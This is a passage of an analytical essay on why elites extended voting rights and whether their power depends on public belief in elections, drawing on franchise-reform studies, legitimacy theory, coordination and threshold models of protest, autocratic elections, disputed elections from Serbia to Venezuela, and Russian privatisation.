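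Nearer revolutions had a larger effect, as the theory predicts. Aidt and Jensen's estimates imply that a revolution 500 kilometres away added about 2.4 points to the electorate, while one 1,500 kilometres away added about 0.5. This makes it less likely that a Europe-wide change caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Distance could also matter because liberal ideas travel more easily between neighbours, so Aidt and Jensen controlled for the number of liberal writers each country had, at home and in exile, and the result held.

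The main weakness is that the big revolutions fell in a few years, especially 1830, 1848 and 1917–18, when much else was happening. When Aidt and Jensen allowed for shocks that affected all countries in the same year, the estimate became slightly smaller and much less certain. Some of the timing also fits poorly. Denmark announced its 1915 reform three days before the Portuguese rising that counts as that year's foreign threat, and the process behind Britain's 1918 reform had begun in 1912. But revolutions in the previous year also predict reform, which is harder to explain as coincidence.

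Even if the correlation is sound, it does not show how the threat worked. Aidt and Jensen accept that reformers inside the elite may have used foreign revolutions to persuade their colleagues. They also find that countries with more unequal incomes responded less to revolutions abroad. In the original model, greater inequality makes it harder to avoid extending the vote, because the poor have more to gain from revolt. But that model assumes the elite cannot fight back, and a very rich elite that can may prefer to pay for soldiers rather than extend the vote.

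### Who got the vote in 1832

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is the best-known example of reform under threat, but some of the evidence that a threat motivated it is weak. Lord Grey, the prime minister, said in 1830 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as an admission that he feared an uprising. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, points out that they garbled the quotation and argues that they misread it. Osborne argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as universal suffrage, which he hoped a modest reform would make unnecessary.

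Osborne's reading fits the rest of the speech better, but there is other evidence of a threat. Riots broke out in Britain in 1830, and more followed when the House of Lords rejected the second version of the bill in October 1831.

The small size of the reform is a bigger problem for the theory. About 23 million people still could not vote after the Act, compared with about 813,000 who could. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that, in their model, extending the vote to a few more people commits the elite to nothing if the poor are still a minority of voters. They suggest adding a middle class to the model to explain gradual reform.

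A radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, had explained the bill in much the same way in November 1831. It described a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each. Tired of their demands, he picks the five strongest, cleverest and most influential, pays them in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five stood for the middle class and the fifteen for the workers. If this is right, the elite was recruiting allies against the majority and needed to convince only those allies.

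Later reforms fit the original model better. The Hyde Park riots of 1866 preceded the Second Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave workers a majority in the towns. Lord Derby's Conservative government passed it, and some historians think Benjamin Disraeli, the party's leader in the House of Commons, was trying to win votes. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this because the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. In Sweden, the Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 but gave way at the end of 1918, after an economic crisis, mass protests and the revolution in Germany.

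### Elites who wanted better government

Elites might also widen the vote without any threat. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, a 2004 article by Lizzeri and Persico, argues that a small electorate encourages politicians to compete by handing out favours, while a large one encourages them to offer programmes that benefit nearly everyone. If those programmes are valuable enough, most of the elite will vote to extend the suffrage.

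In a hypothetical town with a budget of 1,000 and 100 voters, a candidate can divide the money as favours among 51 voters, who get about 20 each, or build a water supply worth 12 to every resident. Promising favours wins the election, because 51 voters prefer 20 to 12. But a voter who doesn't know whether she will be among the 51 can expect only 10 on average, so she would be better off with the water supply. If the town gives the vote to 1,000 people, the favours have to be divided among 501 voters, who get about 2 each, and promising the water supply wins easily. The original voters gain from this reform as long as different voters would have received the favours each time. If the same 51 always got them, they would block the reform.

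Lizzeri and Persico find that the pattern of public spending and party competition in nineteenth-century Britain is consistent with their argument. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* objects that Britain did not begin to spend on public health until decades after the 1832 Reform Act, so reformers should have given such distant benefits little weight. But every major British town founded a professional police force within a few years of the Act and paid for it with new taxes. Police are a public good for people with property to protect, but they also make it easier to put down a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does not predict that a concession to the people would come with so many new police.

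The same town illustrates selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader who needs 51 supporters can give them 20 each, but one who needs 501 can give them only 2 each. The water supply is worth 12 to each supporter however many there are, so once the leader needs more than 83, providing it is a better way to keep their support than handouts.

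The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. If a ruler depends on 10 people out of 1,000 possible supporters, anyone who deserts him has only about a 1 per cent chance of a place in the next coalition, so he can keep their loyalty with small rewards. If he needs 501, a deserter's chance is about even, and the ruler has to offer more. As Goldstein and Salib emphasise, leaders in this theory provide public goods to keep their jobs, whether or not they care about the public.

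The theory explains what leaders do under given rules better than it explains who sets the rules. It also depends on votes deciding who governs. If a president could lose an election and stay in office with the army's help, the winning coalition would be the generals, regardless of the constitution. Even where votes count, wealthy people can spend money to offset them, as Acemoglu and Robinson show in their later work on captured democracy.

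### New wealth against the old state

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that democracy comes from a contest between economic elites, rather than between rich and poor. In their account, manufacturers, merchants and professionals grow rich under a government they do not control. They fear that it will take their wealth, so they press for a share of power to protect themselves.

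This changes what rising inequality means. In a hypothetical society of ten families, nine earn 10 each and the tenth, the landlord's, earns 50. If two of the nine open factories and earn 40 each, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rises from 0.26 to 0.36, although nobody has become poorer. Acemoglu and Robinson would say the poor now had more to gain from revolt, while Ansell and Samuels would say the two factory-owning families had a lot to lose if the landlord's government seized their money.

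Both theories treat democracy as a credible commitment. In Acemoglu and Robinson's, the rich commit to paying the poor, while in Ansell and Samuels's, the state commits to leaving the newly rich alone. Ansell and Samuels's theory explains the British reform of 1832 well, since the middle class gained the vote and workers mostly did not. It is less able to explain the 1867 reform, which they also use as a case. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that middle-class politicians, apart from a few radicals, wanted workers to vote, and one leading opponent of reform warned that it would let the poor tax the rich. The fear of revolution is clear in Germany and Sweden in 1918.

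Different reforms may well have had different causes. A rising middle class could win the first extension of the vote for its own protection, and a frightened elite could grant the next one to workers. That would also help explain why Aidt and Jensen find that revolutions abroad had a substantial effect on reform but do not explain most of its timing.

### Public belief and public force

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite makes concessions only in periods when the poor can revolt. The model does not include legitimacy, so how strongly people feel that they deserve the vote makes no difference.

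Expectations do matter, because giving the poor the vote will keep the peace only if they expect it to last. The poor must also expect one another to join a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that people might stay at home because they think everyone else will, but leave this problem out of their model. Aidt and Jensen's findings suggest that the problem was important, since news of a foreign revolution changes what people expect far more than it changes their strength.

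According to an essay on Bunk, a website about American history, the poor have power because they can disrupt the routines that make elites rich. If so, strikes would matter more than uprisings. The statistical support for this is thin so far. Aidt and Jensen report that the link an earlier study found between strikes and reform disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks common to all of them. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, expects AI to weaken workers' bargaining power, which would remove this leverage even if people could still revolt.

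In the other theories, less depends on the majority. Lizzeri and Persico argue that existing voters want reform for their own benefit, so people without the vote don't have to threaten anyone or believe anything. In selectorate theory, voters must be able to remove a leader, but they only have to compare what the candidates offer. For Ansell and Samuels, the pressure comes from people with money and organisation, who need to believe that a parliament will protect their property.

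None of these theories supports the second premise if "believes in elections" means thinking that the winner deserves obedience. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports it if belief means confidence that votes will keep deciding taxes and spending. If the poor lost that confidence, the vote would be worth less to them, and they might revolt at the next opportunity. The elite therefore has a strong reason to keep elections credible as long as it expects such an opportunity. If AI made revolt impossible, this reason would disappear, even if every voter still believed in elections.

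## Whether power depends on what people believe

Even a government in no danger of revolt needs people to pay taxes, accept court rulings and follow officials' instructions. Threats can achieve some of this, but most people comply most of the time without a policeman nearby. The German sociologist Max Weber thought they do so partly because they believe the people giving orders have a right to. If so, elites who rule through elections need the public to go on believing in elections, which is the second premise. Weber's critics reply that people obey mainly for other reasons, or that their obedience depends on how they expect everyone else to behave.

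### Weber's definition and Beetham's objection

Weber accepted that people also obey out of habit, fear and self-interest. He thought these motives were too unreliable to support a government by themselves, so rulers also try to cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. That belief can rest on tradition, on a leader's extraordinary personal qualities or on legal rules. Elected governments rely mainly on rules, so people who dislike a minister still obey her because she took office properly.

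For Weber, power is legitimate when the people involved believe it is. This definition lets a scholar study why Iranians obeyed Ayatollah Khomeini without deciding whether they should have. But Beetham's *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only a belief, any ruler whose propaganda can produce that belief is legitimate. It would follow that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations, whether or not anything was wrong with how they ruled.

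Beetham instead judges a system of power by standards that its society accepts. Rulers should gain and use power according to the rules, the rules should be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled should give some evidence of consent, for example by voting. A president who cancels an election that the constitution requires has broken the rules even if a televised speech makes her more popular, and her opponents can point to the clause she broke.

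This limits how far an elite can use elections as a tool. It can't keep them legitimate through messaging alone, because officials also have to count the votes and losers have to leave office. Beetham's approach also changes how to read a bad opinion poll, since voters who call politicians crooks may be holding them to standards that the voters still believe in. Beetham's argument shows that belief is not enough for legitimacy, but belief still matters, because what counts as a good justification depends on what people in that society think.

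### What makes people accept authority

Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguish feeling obliged to obey from actually obeying. They expected people to feel more obliged to obey a government they saw as trustworthy and fair, and looked for this pattern in a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. The survey asked whether people agreed that the courts, the police and the tax department always had the right to make others comply. The average respondent had a 78 per cent chance of accepting the courts' authority, 82 per cent for the police and 74 per cent for the tax department.

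For each subject, the table gives the estimated increase in that chance, in percentage points, from people with the least favourable answers to people with the most favourable.

| What the respondent reported | Tax department | Police | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials are honest and enforce the law | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| The government treats people fairly | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| The household never went short of food | 3 | 1 | 2 |

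People who had gone hungry were almost as willing to accept the government's authority as people who had not. Political rights and civil liberties in each country did not explain differences in this willingness either. This result fits poorly with the idea that elections make people feel bound to obey, although a comparison of so few countries could detect only a large effect.

The survey is much weaker evidence about what causes obedience. Levi and colleagues had no data on whether respondents paid taxes or followed court rulings. The same people described both the government and their duty to obey it, so a general liking for the government could explain both answers. Interviewers asked the questions face to face, so someone who feared the police had a good reason to say that the police were entitled to obedience.

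Part of the largest effect may also come from fear, because the measure of competence includes whether people expect the state to punish lawbreakers. In the results for the police, the coefficient for expecting an ordinary criminal to be punished is about three times as large as the one for believing that few police are corrupt. Levi and colleagues suggest that enforcement also matters because people are more willing to pay their share if they know that cheats will have to pay too. The survey can't separate the two explanations. Levi (2019) later wrote that trustworthiness is at best necessary for beliefs in legitimacy, not sufficient.

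The argument that legitimacy makes a country cheaper to govern is more persuasive. Suppose a taxpayer owes 100 and would lose 500 if she evaded the tax and was audited. If she cares only about money, she will pay when the chance of an audit is at least 20 per cent. If evasion would also trouble her conscience as much as losing 80, a 4 per cent chance is enough. With a million such taxpayers, the government needs 40,000 audits a year instead of 200,000. If nobody felt any duty to pay, it could still collect the tax provided it could afford the extra 160,000 audits, so in this example its need for belief depends on the cost of an audit.

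### Obedience without belief

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that authoritarian rulers have more to fear from an organised alternative than from a loss of legitimacy. Someone who despises the government but has nobody to join can only obey or go to prison. She has a real choice once a trade union or a banned party offers another future and can unite people behind it. A despised regime can therefore last for decades if it destroys every organisation that might replace it. The killings that destroyed Colombia's Unión Patriótica, for example, removed an alternative without improving anyone's opinion of the old parties.

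Przeworski also thought that democracy could survive on self-interest alone. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) sets out the argument as a choice between holding elections and fighting for permanent control. Suppose a party of the rich would win a fight 80 per cent of the time, and fighting would destroy 30 per cent of what is at stake.

Rich party's expected share from fighting: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent

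Poor party's expected share from fighting: 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent

Both sides prefer elections as long as the rich win between 56 and 86 per cent of them. If the rich win only half, they do better by staging a coup. Neither side has to think that the winner deserves to govern. The rich keep elections because they win often enough, which fits the third premise. Public belief matters only if it changes the odds.

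Fearon objects that in this account a coin toss would work as well as an election, and an agreement to divide the spoils would work better. Przeworski answers that no agreement can cover everything a government will have to decide, so the parties settle what they can and let elections determine who decides the rest. That explains why they might take turns governing, but Fearon still finds elections "bizarrely elaborate" as a way of choosing at random.

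In a model by the economists Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, 2016), elections are a better way for ruling elites to share power than the alternatives, even when citizens cannot rebel and the government redistributes nothing. If real elites resemble those in the model, they have a reason to keep elections that does not depend on the public.

In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, Marquez (2015) argues that legitimacy seems to explain obedience only because the concept covers several different and often inconsistent accounts of why people obey. He thinks social scientists should study those mechanisms directly. A shopkeeper might pay her taxes because an inspector visits every spring, because her accountant files the form without asking her, or because she thinks parliament has a right to tax her. If all three were true and she lost her respect for parliament,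 the inspector and the accountant would still get the tax paid.

Explanations based on legitimacy can also be circular. If the only evidence that a government was legitimate is that it lasted, legitimacy cannot explain why it lasted. Levi and colleagues avoid this by measuring beliefs separately, but they would need matching data on behaviour to complete the test. Marquez's criticism is a good reason to reject loose claims that power rests on belief, but it doesn't rule out a sense of duty as one reason people obey, as it was for the taxpayer with a conscience.

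### Expecting others to resist

People may have a selfish reason to defend a constitution if they expect others to defend it too. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler can violate the rights of one group or of both. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

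Suppose the ruler plans to take 4 a year from the merchants and offers the farmers 1 to stay out of it. Resisting would cost the farmers 2, so standing aside leaves them 3 better off this year. But suppose both groups understand that whoever stands aside will get no help later. If the farmers stand aside, the ruler can take 4 a year from them too, starting next year. If they value each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, those losses equal a loss of 36 today, so they help the merchants. The ruler expects this and leaves both groups alone.

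If the farmers expect the merchants to stay at home whatever happens, they lose 2 by resisting and achieve nothing, so the ruler can rob both groups indefinitely. The groups' incomes and moral opinions may be the same in both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. The farmers don't have to like the merchants or think the constitution is just.

Coordination is harder in a country of millions, because people know what the government has done to them but not what it has done to everyone else. A ruler can cheat many people while each of them thinks hardly anyone else has a complaint. Fearon shows that if nobody notices protests below a certain size, the only peaceful outcome without elections is one in which the ruler keeps everything. Elections solve the coordination problem because their date is public, so everyone notices if the ruler cancels the vote. The result also combines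 what millions of people know separately about how well the government has treated them.

In Fearon's model, elections also spare citizens unnecessary revolts. Suppose the harvest fails one year in ten even under an honest ruler, and citizens cannot tell a failed harvest from theft. Without elections, they have to revolt after every bad year, because otherwise the ruler could steal and blame the weather. If each revolt does them 40 units of harm, they lose an average of 4 units a year. With elections, they can vote the ruler out instead. They sometimes remove an honest ruler this way, but the ruler leaves without a fight because staying would bring on the revolt.

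On this account, elections depend on people believing that enough others will act if the government ignores the result. A citizen could think that both candidates are crooks chosen by rich donors and still protest when the president cancels the vote. The belief that others will act also restrains the elite, so an elite that wanted to act unchecked would want the public to lose that belief.

The arrangement is vulnerable to fraud that is hard to see. A president can pack the electoral commission, buy a television station and add votes in a few districts without any of these steps being a clear signal for everyone to protest. Independent observers can make the signal clearer. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers were assigned to polling stations nearly at random, and the incumbent did almost 6 per cent worse at the stations they visited. This suggests that observers reduce fraud,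 but it isn't evidence that their reports help people to protest together.

Fearon's broader evidence comes from 1989 to 1992, when the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Incomes and political values change too slowly to explain so many transitions at once, whereas news of a successful protest abroad can change expectations within days. But the collapse of Soviet power also changed which governments could count on foreign money and weapons, and Fearon does not claim that his models explain how democracy spreads.

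The coordination view is weakest at explaining why any one person would join a protest. Fearon acknowledges that in a large population nobody would notice if one person stayed at home. Organised groups can put pressure on their members, and a protest may become safe or even enjoyable once the crowd is large, but this doesn't explain why the first few people join. Those most likely to go first are people who think a stolen election is an outrage, so the sense of right that Weber described may matter most among a small number of people.

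A ruler's power also need not depend on the expectations of the whole public. In Fearon's model, a ruler has to satisfy only a group large enough to remove her. If the generals and large landowners can remove her by themselves, they can demand a share of the wealth while everyone else gets nothing. Hume made a similar point about the emperor's guard.

### When nobody believes but everyone complies

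People often hide their opinions to avoid trouble. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the social benefits of being on the popular side against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore what a revolution would do for them, because one person's support can hardly affect whether it happens.

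Suppose everyone in a country privately thinks its elections are a sham, but each person thinks that almost everyone else believes in them. Let S be the share of people whom everyone expects to speak out, and suppose that pretending costs each person 3:

Value of defending elections in public: 10 × (1 − S) − 3

Value of calling them a sham: 10 × S

If people expect 5 per cent to speak out, defending elections is worth 6.5 to them and speaking out is worth 0.5. So they all defend elections, and each takes the others' praise as sincere. A pollster who asked them face to face would find complete confidence in elections, even though nobody believes in them. The winners would take office as usual, and the police would follow their orders.

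In this example, it is enough for people to think that others believe in elections, so the second premise is false if it means that each member of the public must privately believe in them. The two options become equally attractive when S is 35 per cent. If people came to expect that 40 per cent would speak out, all of them would, even if they had learned nothing new about elections. It might be enough for everyone to see the police fail to arrest a heckler.

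Private opinion still affects how easily the system breaks down. In Kuran's model, if pretending were no burden, people would speak out only once they expected more than half the country to do so, but if the burden were 8, the turning point would be 10 per cent. Growing private contempt for elections can therefore make them much more fragile while everyone still praises them in public. Kuran also gives some people's public support more weight than others', so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

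This explanation is hard to test because researchers usually learn about hidden opinions only after a government has fallen, when people have good reason to say they had always opposed it. The explanation also fits dictatorships better than open democracies. Where people can call an election rigged on television without losing their jobs, opinion polls should be closer to what they think. But even there, people who openly distrust elections may keep obeying the winners because they expect everyone else to.

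### A hundred people in a square

The example of the sham elections is simpler than real life because everyone in it has the same turning point. In Kuran's own model, people differ in what they privately want, so they change sides at different points. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much such differences can matter. He defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. The threshold depends on what the person would gain from protesting and on the danger, which usually falls as the crowd grows.

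Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which makes two and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are protesting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still protests, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of protesters falls from 100 to one. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

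The result does not depend on such evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell curve, in which people wait for 25 others on average, and gradually increased how much they differed while keeping that average fixed. The number of protesters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. Friendships can matter too. Someone who needs to see half the crowd protesting, but counts each friend as two strangers, may join when only 48 of 100 people are protesting if most of her friends are among them.

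A crowd can be nearly unanimous and still do nothing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will act once one other person has. They all badly want to act, but nobody goes first. Everyone in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 protests, even though that crowd is much less eager on average.

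Macy and Evtushenko also found a limit to Granovetter's result. The people in his model never make mistakes, whereas real people sometimes join early on a whim or stay at home when they meant to come. When they added a few such errors to groups of 100 near the critical point of the bell curve, the protest eventually spread to everyone. Without the errors, it spread to nearly everyone in only about a quarter of the groups. Errors helped larger groups even more, because more people means more chances for someone to fill a gap. The average may therefore be a better guide to what happens in a country of millions than in a crowd in a square.

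The size of the effect depends on whether others see the people who join early. In the simulation, every stray protester counts towards other people's thresholds. Police who arrest the first few before anyone notices can keep the gaps open. Errors also take time to build up, so the average may better predict whether people will eventually protest than when.

*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) treats institutions as stabilised sets of expectations, which can be reliable for a long time and then change suddenly. Average confidence is therefore a poor guide to when an election system fails. In one country, confidence could fall from 60 to 40 per cent without any unrest because nobody is willing to act first. In another, a fall of only 5 points could bring down the government because everyone else had been waiting for the few who changed their minds. A typical poll of 1,000 people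 would include only about ten of the 1 per cent most willing to act, too few to show whether anyone would follow them, even if they answered honestly.

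## What happens when elections or property rights lose credibility

Some rulers have lost power after most people came to think they had stolen an election, but others have stayed in office for years. Those who stayed are evidence against the idea that elites can use elections only while the public believes in them. Owners can also keep their property when the public objects to how they got it. Most Russians thought the country's privatisation should be revised, yet many of the owners it created kept their companies for decades.

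### Why autocrats hold elections

Elected dictators have become more common, although a dictator who can jail his opponents would seem to have little use for elections. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, collected data on rulers of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who started in the 1970s, 14 per cent first took office through an election, compared with 56 per cent of those who started in the 2000s. Dictators also became less violent. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 to 16 per cent between the same two groups.

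In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) explain both changes by how these rulers stay in power. In their theory, a small, well-informed group can tell directly whether a ruler is competent, but the rest of the public judges by living standards and by what they hear. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. To prevent this, he can pay for propaganda, censor independent media, buy the silence of the informed group or equip the police. Each uses money that could have raised living standards and made him look better. Elections help him because winning against real opponents makes him look popular, so he lets other parties run and then beats them with biased news coverage and harassment.

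In this theory, public belief in the ruler matters more than belief in elections. A voter may know that television favours the president and still think he has managed the economy well. A ruler who fails to persuade the public can also rely on the police. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 government crackdowns on unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011, each of which killed more than 25 people. The violence was risky, since it increased protest in 30 per cent of cases, but it caused defections from the security forces in only 17 per cent.

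Elections have other uses that do not require the public to trust the count. A ruler can use them to reward cooperative opponents with seats in parliament, find out where his support is weak, and show potential plotters that his party can still draw large crowds.

### Elections as a danger to autocrats

An election also gives a ruler's opponents a date on which to act. In *Autocratic Elections*, Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017) tested whether elections lengthen or shorten the lives of autocratic regimes, using data on 259 regimes and 199 breakdowns in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. Years with an election for chief executive made up 10 per cent of all years in the sample but 35 per cent of the breakdowns, so regimes broke down in about 18 per cent of those years, against less than 4 per cent of other years. After allowing for income, growth, army size and regime age, they still estimate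 that the risk of breakdown was five to seven times higher in election years.

Their main model combines a harmful effect that halves every year with a protective one that halves every eight years. Its coefficients imply the following:

| Years since the last election | Odds of breakdown, compared with a similar regime that has held no elections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as high |
| 1 | 1.2 times as high |
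| 2 | 0.8 times as high |
| 5 | 0.6 times as high |

On these figures, a ruler who survives the first year or so after an election is safer than if he had never held it. But the protective effect is much less certain than the early danger. In a simpler version of the model, which accounts only for whether the regime held an election in the past five years, the protective effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

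Regimes in trouble may also be more likely to call elections, so the trouble could explain both the election and the breakdown. In Guatemala in March 1982, the military government's chosen candidate won a presidential election amid accusations of fraud, and army officers staged a coup about two weeks later. But the choice of candidate may already have divided the army. To deal with this problem, Knutsen and colleagues used the spread of elections from country to country, which puts pressure on governments to hold them for reasons unrelated to their own stability. They still found the short-term danger, but the evidence for the long-term benefit was again weaker.

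A breakdown does not always remove the elite from power. In Guatemala, one military government replaced another in 1982. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party won the presidency that year with 74.4 per cent of the vote. The party had used regular elections for decades to win over some opponents and discourage the rest, and it kept the presidency until 2000.

### Why fraud brings people onto the streets

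People put up with corrupt officials for years and then revolt over a stolen election. The political scientist Tucker argues in *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions* that protest becomes safer and more worthwhile when people think major fraud changed who won.

Suppose the police in a city can arrest 500 people a day. A driver who refuses to pay a policeman a bribe is alone, so the policeman can easily arrest him. If 100,000 people protest against a stolen election on the same day, each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of arrest. If the protesters get the fraud reversed, they also remove the government, which the driver could not do by refusing the bribe.

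Elections have further advantages as occasions for protest. The dispute has to be settled before the winner takes office, so people who want to act know they cannot wait. Foreign journalists and observers are in the country, which may discourage the government from shooting protesters. The opposition has often already agreed on one candidate and can tell people where to go.

Tucker sets out to explain why people protest after fraud, not why some protests succeed. Like Fearon, he cannot fully explain why any one person joins a large crowd.

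### Four disputed elections

In each of these elections, voters had some evidence against the official result:

| Election | Official result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia, September 2000 | Koštunica 48.2%, so a run-off against Milošević | Opposition count: Koštunica 55%, Milošević 35% |
| Ukraine, November 2004 | Yanukovych 49.5%, Yushchenko 46.6% | Exit polls: Yushchenko 52%, Yanukovych 43% |
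| Belarus, August 2020 | Lukashenko 80.1%, Tsikhanouskaya 10.1% | Photographs of ballots sent in by hundreds of thousands of voters |
| Venezuela, July 2024 | Maduro 52%, González 43% | Printed tallies from over 80% of voting machines: González 67%, Maduro 30% |

Slobodan Milošević called the Serbian vote early because he expected to win. The opposition had 25,000 monitors, so it could announce its own count within days. Over 200,000 people filled the streets of Belgrade, and on 5 October, the day after the Constitutional Court annulled the election, more than half a million marched on the city and took over parliament and state television. The army stayed in its barracks and most police did not fight. The commander of a feared special unit had already promised the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić that it would not intervene. Milošević resigned the next day, and in 2001 Serbia's new government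 sent him to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague.

Milošević's allies lost much less than he did. Men from the same special unit murdered Đinđić, by then prime minister, in 2003. Milošević's Socialist Party was back in government by 2008, and Aleksandar Vučić, his former information minister, became president in 2017.

Ukrainians were more divided. Many in the east supported Viktor Yanukovych, the government's candidate. But enough people believed the run-off count was false to occupy central Kyiv for weeks in freezing weather. Interior ministry troops set out for the city but turned back after army and security service officers warned against using force. The Supreme Court ordered a new run-off, which Viktor Yushchenko won. Yanukovych still received 44.2 per cent of the vote, with more than 12,000 international observers monitoring the election.

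The old ruling group lost the presidency and at least one valuable asset, Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steelworks. In 2004 the state had sold it for about $800 million to buyers who included the outgoing president's son-in-law. The new government took it back and sold it to a foreign company for $4.8 billion. The ruling group's other losses were mostly temporary, and Yanukovych became prime minister in 2006 and president in 2010. Tucker argues that the crowds had been protesting against abuse of power more than for Yushchenko. Within a few months, one Ukrainian newspaper complained that only the people in power had changed.

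Belarus had no free opinion polls, so nobody knows exactly how many people believed that Alexander Lukashenko had won 80 per cent of the vote. The crowds in Minsk, which may have exceeded 200,000, suggest that many did not. Riot police detained about 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them. Some individual officers resigned, but no large unit changed sides. Russia offered a loan and a reserve of its own police. Over the following months, the authorities arrested tens of thousands of people, many of them at home or at work after the marches, when the crowd no longer protected them.

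Lukashenko kept his office but lost much of his independence. He had spent years playing Russia off against the West, but after 2020 he could turn only to Russia. In February 2022 Russian troops invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory. Western governments restricted his country's exports, including potash, one of its main sources of foreign income. He still held a presidential election in January 2025, and his officials credited him with about 87 per cent of the vote. That December he released 123 prisoners, including some of the leaders of the 2020 protests, and the United States agreed to lift its potash sanctions.

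Of the four, Venezuelans had the best evidence against the official result. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results for individual polling stations, while the opposition posted its copies of the tallies online. More than 20 people died in the protests that followed, and the government arrested about 2,000. Military leaders declared their loyalty to Maduro. Edmundo González, the opposition's candidate, fled to Spain, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

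American forces, not Venezuelan protesters, removed Maduro from power. They seized him in Caracas in January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. The stolen election may have made him an easier target, because Washington did not recognise him as president. But American prosecutors had first charged him in 2020, so an honest victory might not have saved him. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, so his ruling group kept the presidency even though the tallies showed that it had lost the election by more than two to one.

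In these four cases, the rulers who fell were the ones whose security forces would not fight for them. Neither the number of people who disbelieved the result nor the quality of their evidence explains the difference. I would not make too much of this comparison, because the cases were chosen for how they ended and differed in other ways. Serbia had lost a war the year before. Ukraine had a Supreme Court that would rule against the government, and rich businessmen on both sides, one of whom owned a television channel that supported Yushchenko. Lukashenko had Russia's backing. These differences probably affect what soldiers do, since an officer has less reason to obey a ruler who looks likely to fall.

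Public disbelief may affect soldiers too. In Belgrade and Kyiv, commanders had to think about what would happen to them if they fired on enormous crowds and the ruler fell anyway. So disbelief can help remove a ruler, but only if it is widespread and visible enough to change the minds of a few armed people, which it was not in Minsk or Caracas.

### Property that most people thought should change hands

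Russia privatised most of its industry in the early 1990s. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in some of its most valuable companies as collateral. It never repaid the loans, and the banks sold the shares cheaply, mostly to themselves or their associates. Yukos, a large oil company, sold for about $300 million, and by 2003 its market value was more than $30 billion.

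*Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2007) analyses a 2006 survey in which 1,000 people in each of 28 formerly communist countries said what should happen to most privatised companies. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer in four countries and in the whole region.

| | The state should take them back and keep them | The state should take them back and resell them more openly | Owners should keep them if they pay what they are worth | Owners should keep them as they are |
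|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 36.7 | 13.3 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| Slovakia | 34.2 | 8.7 | 39.9 | 17.1 |
| Bulgaria | 28.8 | 15.8 | 48.3 | 7.2 |
| Estonia | 22.4 | 10.7 | 22.6 | 44.4 |
| All 28 countries | 29.0 | 16.7 | 34.8 | 19.4 |

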